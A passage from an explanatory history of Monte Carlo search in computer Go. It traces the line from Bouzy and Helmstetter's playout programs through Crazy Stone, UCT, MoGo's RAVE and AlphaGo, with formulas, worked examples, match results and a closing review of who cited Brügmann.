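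In the tests, looking two moves ahead did slightly worse than looking one move ahead, by 2.1 points for Olga and 2.4 for Oleg. Those differences are within the margin of error, and Olga's test also mixed two methods. The two-move version used AMAF so that a game could finish in two hours, while its one-move opponent used the stronger progressive pruning. Still, the deeper search took far more computation and brought no visible benefit.

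Bouzy and Helmstetter's main explanation was statistical. Suppose the opponent has eleven replies, all with a true value of 0, and each average has a typical random error of 1 point. Minimax picks the lowest, which will be about −1.58 on average, so the program overestimates the opponent's best reply.

The distortion can change the ranking of moves because its size depends on the replies to each move. If a second move allows one reply with a true value of −1 and ten with a value of 0, the lowest average after it will be about −1.77. The first move's true value is a full point higher, but its lowest average is only 0.19 points higher. The lowest average for each move also varies by about 0.6 points from one set of playouts to the next, so the program will often choose the wrong move.

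The problem nearly disappears when one reply is better than the others by 4 points, because random errors then seldom hide it. Otherwise the program needs more playouts to reduce the errors, but it also has to divide its playouts among all the pairs of moves and replies. Choosing the maximum at the end adds a bias in the other direction, because it favours moves whose estimates were too high by chance. Averaging the replies would avoid these distortions but would again give a crushing reply no more weight than any other. Rémi Coulom found a workable compromise in 2006.

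### Against other programs

Finally, Bouzy and Helmstetter played Olga and Oleg against Indigo and GNU Go, a free program with extensive Go knowledge. Olga used progressive pruning, and Oleg used AMAF with K = 2.

| Winner | Loser | Average margin on 9x9 |
|---|---|---|
| Olga | Oleg | 10.4 points |
| Oleg | Indigo | 4.9 points |
| Indigo | Olga | 1.8 points |
| GNU Go | Indigo | 8.7 points |
| GNU Go | Oleg | 31.5 points |
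| GNU Go | Olga | 33.7 points |

Two programs with very little Go knowledge had matched Indigo, which had a great deal. But GNU Go beat them by a much larger margin than it beat Indigo, so their even results against Indigo did not mean they were as strong as Indigo against every opponent. Their main weakness was tactics.

Larger boards were harder still. Over twenty games on a 13x13 board, Olga finished an average of 17 points behind Indigo. On the 19x19 board, Oleg lost seven games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points, using 50,000 playouts per move and about three hours per game. Oleg typically built one large connected group in the centre, with just enough territory to live, while GNU Go took the sides. Gobble had lost to Many Faces in much the same way ten years earlier.

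Bouzy and Helmstetter still thought the approach was promising, because computers would keep getting faster. They planned to add tactical search and, as Brügmann had suggested, to put patterns into the playouts.

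## How did random playouts lead to AlphaGo?

By 2003, playouts gave a rough estimate of a position's value, but looking a second move ahead had not made programs stronger. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, a computer scientist in Lille, found a way to search deeper. His paper that year, *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describes the 9x9 program Crazy Stone and the method now known as Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. The program builds a tree of positions during the playouts and uses their results to choose which lines later playouts explore.

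### Crazy Stone

The tree starts with only the current position, and every playout begins there. When a playout passes through a stored position that an earlier playout visited, the program also stores the next position. For each stored position, it records the number of playouts that passed through, their total score and how widely the scores varied. After a playout leaves the tree, it continues to the end of the game with random moves, guided by a few simple rules about captures and eyes.

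A tree of this kind can record that a move is good only after certain other moves, as Brügmann's higher-order averages would have done. But Crazy Stone stored only the sequences that its playouts reached, and they reached promising sequences more often.

After a position has had 81 visits on a 9x9 board, Crazy Stone begins to favour the moves that have done well there. It chooses each move with a probability proportional to

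exp(−2.4(μ₀ − μ)/√(2(σ₀² + σ²))) + ε.

μ₀ is the estimated value of the best move, μ is the estimated value of the move being considered, and σ₀ and σ are the uncertainties of these estimates. Suppose a move is 3 points behind the best one. If both estimates are uncertain by 3 points, the exponential is 0.30, so the move gets about three playouts for every ten that the best move gets. If both uncertainties fall to 1 point, the exponential is 0.03.

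The small number ε keeps the probability above zero. Progressive pruning, which Bouzy and Helmstetter had used, permanently discarded weak-looking moves. Coulom considered this dangerous in a tree, because a move may look bad until the search finds a strong follow-up.

The program also had to give each position a value based on the moves that follow it. The average of all the playouts is too low for the player to move, because it includes playouts that tried bad moves. The value of the best-looking move is too high, the same bias that Bouzy and Helmstetter had found when they looked two moves ahead. Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's games against itself, and combined the two values to reduce the errors.

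| Playouts from the position | Error of the overall average, in points | Error of the highest move value | Error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.3 | +37.0 | −1.4 |
| 1,024 | −4.9 | +7.9 | +0.1 |
| 8,192 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| 262,144 | −0.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Coulom treated the mixture's own estimate, taken after twice as many playouts, as the true value. This favours the mixture somewhat, but it can't explain an error of 37 points.

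On a 9x9 board, the mixture at first weights the overall average as 162 playouts and the best move by its own number of playouts. The overall average therefore makes up 62% of the result when the best move has had 100 playouts, and 14% when it has had 1,000. The program relies more on the best move as it gathers more evidence about that move.

In 100-game matches, Crazy Stone won 61% of its games against a 2005 version of Bouzy's Indigo. Against GNU Go, it won 25% with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen. The standard error of each figure is nearly 5 percentage points, so part of the improvement with more time may be chance. Most of the losses to GNU Go came from deep tactics such as ladders. Still, Oleg and Olga had lost heavily to GNU Go three years earlier. Coulom reports in the abstract of the published paper that Crazy Stone went on to win the 9x9 gold medal at the 2006 Computer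 Olympiad. He did not think searching a tree of whole-board positions was reasonable on the 19x19 board.

### UCT

In the same year, *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, presented another way to distribute playouts. It started from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to lose as little as possible while finding the best one. A gambler who plays only the machine that looks best may miss a better one, but testing the others costs money.

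A known solution, UCB1, adds a bonus to each machine's average and plays the machine with the highest total. UCT, short for "UCB applied to trees", treats every position in a search tree as a separate bandit problem, with the moves as the machines. It chooses the move with the highest value of

average + c√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of playouts that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried the move, and c determines the size of the bonus. When the opponent is to move, the average counts the opponent's results.

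Suppose c is 1, move A has won 60 of 100 playouts, and move B has won 12 of 25. N is 125, so the scores are

- A: 0.60 + √(ln 125 / 100) ≈ 0.82
- B: 0.48 + √(ln 125 / 25) ≈ 0.92

UCT tries B next because B has had fewer playouts, even though its average is lower. If B kept winning 48% of the time, it would get about 18 more playouts before A's score was higher again.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for games of limited length and with a large enough bonus, the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root tends to zero as the number of playouts grows. The number of times UCT tries an inferior move grows only with the logarithm of the total number of playouts. Going from a thousand playouts to a million doubles that logarithm, so inferior moves take up a shrinking share of the playouts and the overall average approaches the value of the best move. The same happens at each level of the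 tree, so the averages approach the minimax values. The theorem does not give the number of playouts a real game of Go would need.

In tests on artificial game trees, the number of playouts UCT needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of final positions, much as for alpha-beta search. For random sampling without a growing tree, the error rate levelled off at a substantial value as playouts increased.

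UCT uses plain averages, which Coulom had called simple but very inefficient. His 2007 slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, still present the UCT rule with them. Gelly and Silver wrote in 2011 that the average had proved the most robust and effective choice in Go and elsewhere. Later programs kept Coulom's growing tree but not his mixture.

### MoGo and the return of AMAF

The first Go program to use UCT was MoGo, which Gelly, Wang, Munos and Teytaud described in *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go* (2006). They also made the playouts less random. After each move by the opponent, a player in a MoGo playout follows the first of these rules that applies:

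1. If the move left some of the player's stones with a single liberty, save them.
2. If a point next to the move, including diagonally, matches a simple pattern such as a cut between stones, play there.
3. If any enemy stones can be captured, capture them.
4. Otherwise, play at random.

In 1993, Brügmann had suggested using patterns in playouts, and Bouzy had since added them to Indigo. MoGo's rules encouraged sensible local replies. The first rule also addressed the weakness that had made Gobble lose so many endgames, because pointless threats look less useful when the opponent in a playout answers them.

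Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, tested UCT against GNU Go on a 9x9 board, with 3,000 playouts per move. UCT won about 2% of its games with random playouts and 24% with playouts that followed MoGo's rules.

Stronger play did not always make better playouts, though. Gelly and Silver also tried a way of choosing playout moves that a program had learned by playing against itself. With little added randomness, it won more than 90% of games played directly against MoGo's rules. But in a separate test against GNU Go's weakest setting, with 5,000 playouts per move, UCT won only 9% of its games with the learned method and 49% with MoGo's rules. Gelly and Silver suggest that each way of choosing moves has its own bias. If the playouts too often reach outcomes that are unlikely in real play, their averages will be misleading even when the individual moves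 are good.

They also brought back AMAF. Ordinary UCT must try each move separately in every position before it can compare them. With rapid action value estimation, or RAVE, each position in the tree also keeps its own AMAF averages, based on the playouts that pass through it. The program combines the two estimates as

(1 − β)Q + βQ̃, with β = √(k/(3N + k)),

where Q is the direct average, Q̃ is the AMAF average, N is the number of playouts through the position, and k is the number at which both averages get equal weight. If k is 1,000, the AMAF average has 88% of the weight after 100 playouts, 50% after 1,000 and 18% after 10,000. AMAF thus provides a quick first estimate, and its bias matters less and less as direct evidence accumulates.

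With RAVE, MoGo's win rate against GNU Go rose from 24% to between 50% and 60%, depending on k. Each setting had 2,300 games, so chance cannot account for the gain.

Gelly and Silver later derived a second formula for β that takes the size of the bias into account. If n playouts tried the move directly, m playouts contributed to its AMAF average, and the AMAF average is off by b, the formula for a roughly even position is

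β = m/(n + m + 4nmb²).

With 100 direct playouts and 1,000 for AMAF, an unbiased AMAF average would get 91% of the weight. A bias of ten percentage points in the win rate would reduce that to 20%. The new formula raised MoGo's 9x9 rating by 80 Elo points; a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

In tests of RAVE with tens of thousands of playouts per move, the best exploration bonus was zero. A move that the program doesn't choose immediately often occurs later in the same playout, so its AMAF average keeps changing. Gobble had relied on the same effect.

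MoGo also counted wins and losses instead of points. This works better, which Gelly and Silver call surprising because it uses less information. A program that counts wins takes risks when behind and plays safe when ahead, whereas one that counts points may risk a winning position for a larger margin.

The 2007 version of MoGo was the first program to reach dan level on the 9x9 board and the first to beat a professional there. On the 19x19 board, it reached 2 kyu against human players on an online Go server. By 2011 The Many Faces of Go, Gobble's opponent in 1993, had combined its Go knowledge with MCTS and RAVE and held a rank of 2 dan on the same server.

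### AlphaGo

MCTS programs were still far from professional strength on the full board when Silver, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). AlphaGo combined MCTS with neural networks, which are functions whose many adjustable numbers are fitted to data during training.

The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move. The researchers trained it on about 30 million positions from online games between strong amateurs, and it predicted the human player's move in 57% of positions it had not seen. The search adds a bonus to each move's average. This bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a higher probability, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often. AlphaGo therefore spends little time on moves that a good player would hardly consider.

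The value network estimates the result of the game from a position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. To train it, the researchers had an improved policy network play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. When they trained on many positions from each game, the network memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate new positions.

The value network's estimate is closely related to Abramson's expected outcome, but with both sides following the strong policy network instead of playing at random. It was nearly as accurate as playing those games out and used 15,000 times less computation.

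AlphaGo still used playouts. They followed a much simpler policy based on small patterns, which needed 2 microseconds to choose a move where the policy network needed 3 milliseconds. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo combined both evaluations:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

where v is the value network's estimate, z is +1 or −1 for the result of one fast playout, and λ is 0.5. If the network gives +0.4 and the playout ends in a loss, V is −0.3. One result like this is very noisy, but AlphaGo averages it with the others from the same part of the tree.

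Silver and colleagues tested the components by removing them, with five seconds per move on the same machine:

| Evaluation | Elo with the policy network | Elo without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and playouts | 2890 | 2077 |
| Playouts only | 2416 | 1457 |
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 |

Paired with the policy network, playouts made a stronger program than the value network did, but a program using both beat each of them in at least 95% of games. The researchers attributed this to the two methods making up for each other's weaknesses. The value network approximates the results of strong play, while the playouts score weaker games exactly. Even without playouts, AlphaGo was stronger than every earlier program in the tournament. The best of those was a later version of Crazy Stone, rated 1929 Elo.

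AlphaGo did not use AMAF or RAVE, although most Monte Carlo Go programs of the time did. Silver and colleagues found that these "biased heuristics" seemed to bring no additional benefit when the policy network guided the search. RAVE had provided a rough early estimate of which moves were good after few playouts, and the policy network could provide one before the first playout.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a formal match, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals, 4–1, according to a University of Alberta timeline.

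AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts the following year. It used a single network to choose moves and predict the winner, and it learned by playing against itself, without human games (DeepMind, 2017). Its only input from the board was the stones, without the features people had designed for earlier versions. It kept the tree search, which researchers still call Monte Carlo tree search even though it no longer plays random games.

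### Who cited Brügmann?

The papers behind these programs show how much of this history leads back to 1993.

| Work | Cites Brügmann | Cites Abramson | Cites Bouzy and Helmstetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulom, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006 | No | No | Yes |
| Gelly and Silver, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silver and colleagues, 2016 | No | No | Yes |

Coulom's acknowledgements are more specific evidence of influence than a citation alone. He thanks Bruno Bouzy and Guillaume Chaslot for introducing him to Monte Carlo Go, and says that much of his inspiration came from their discussions. Bouzy had tested Brügmann's ideas in 2003, so a documented path connects Gobble to Crazy Stone. Bouzy and Helmstetter had started from Abramson's simpler method, so the path also leads back to him.

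Brügmann's work is linked more directly to MoGo, whose creators cited him in 2006. Sylvain Gelly and David Silver credited him with AMAF when they introduced RAVE a year later, and Silver was later the lead researcher on AlphaGo (Ukhanova, *Seminal Ideas from 2007*, 2017). The AlphaGo paper cites Bouzy and Helmstetter even for AMAF, so readers have to follow its references a step further to find Brügmann.

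Kocsis and Szepesvári took the rule in UCT from bandit theory and built on earlier sampling methods for planning under uncertainty. They mention Go as one of several games in which Monte Carlo search had worked, but no part of their algorithm depends on Gobble. They and Coulom acknowledge a close forerunner outside Go, a 2005 planning algorithm by Chang, Fu, Hu and Marcus. It used upper confidence bounds to guide sampling in a tree, but it did not store the values for later visits.

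Playouts also developed separately in games of chance. In 1996 Tesauro and Galperin published a method for improving backgammon play with simulated games, and others used simulations in Scrabble and poker. Silver and colleagues cite the backgammon and Scrabble work as the basis for AlphaGo's use of a value function, because those programs could stop a simulated game early and estimate the result.

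Some similarities have no documented connection to Gobble. Coulom's rule for choosing moves resembles the temperature rule in Oleg, but he compares it to formulas from bandit research. He also does not link his tree to Brügmann's higher-order averages.

Gobble never built a tree, so it was not the first Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) program. Gelly and Silver call it the first Monte Carlo Go program and credit Crazy Stone with introducing MCTS.
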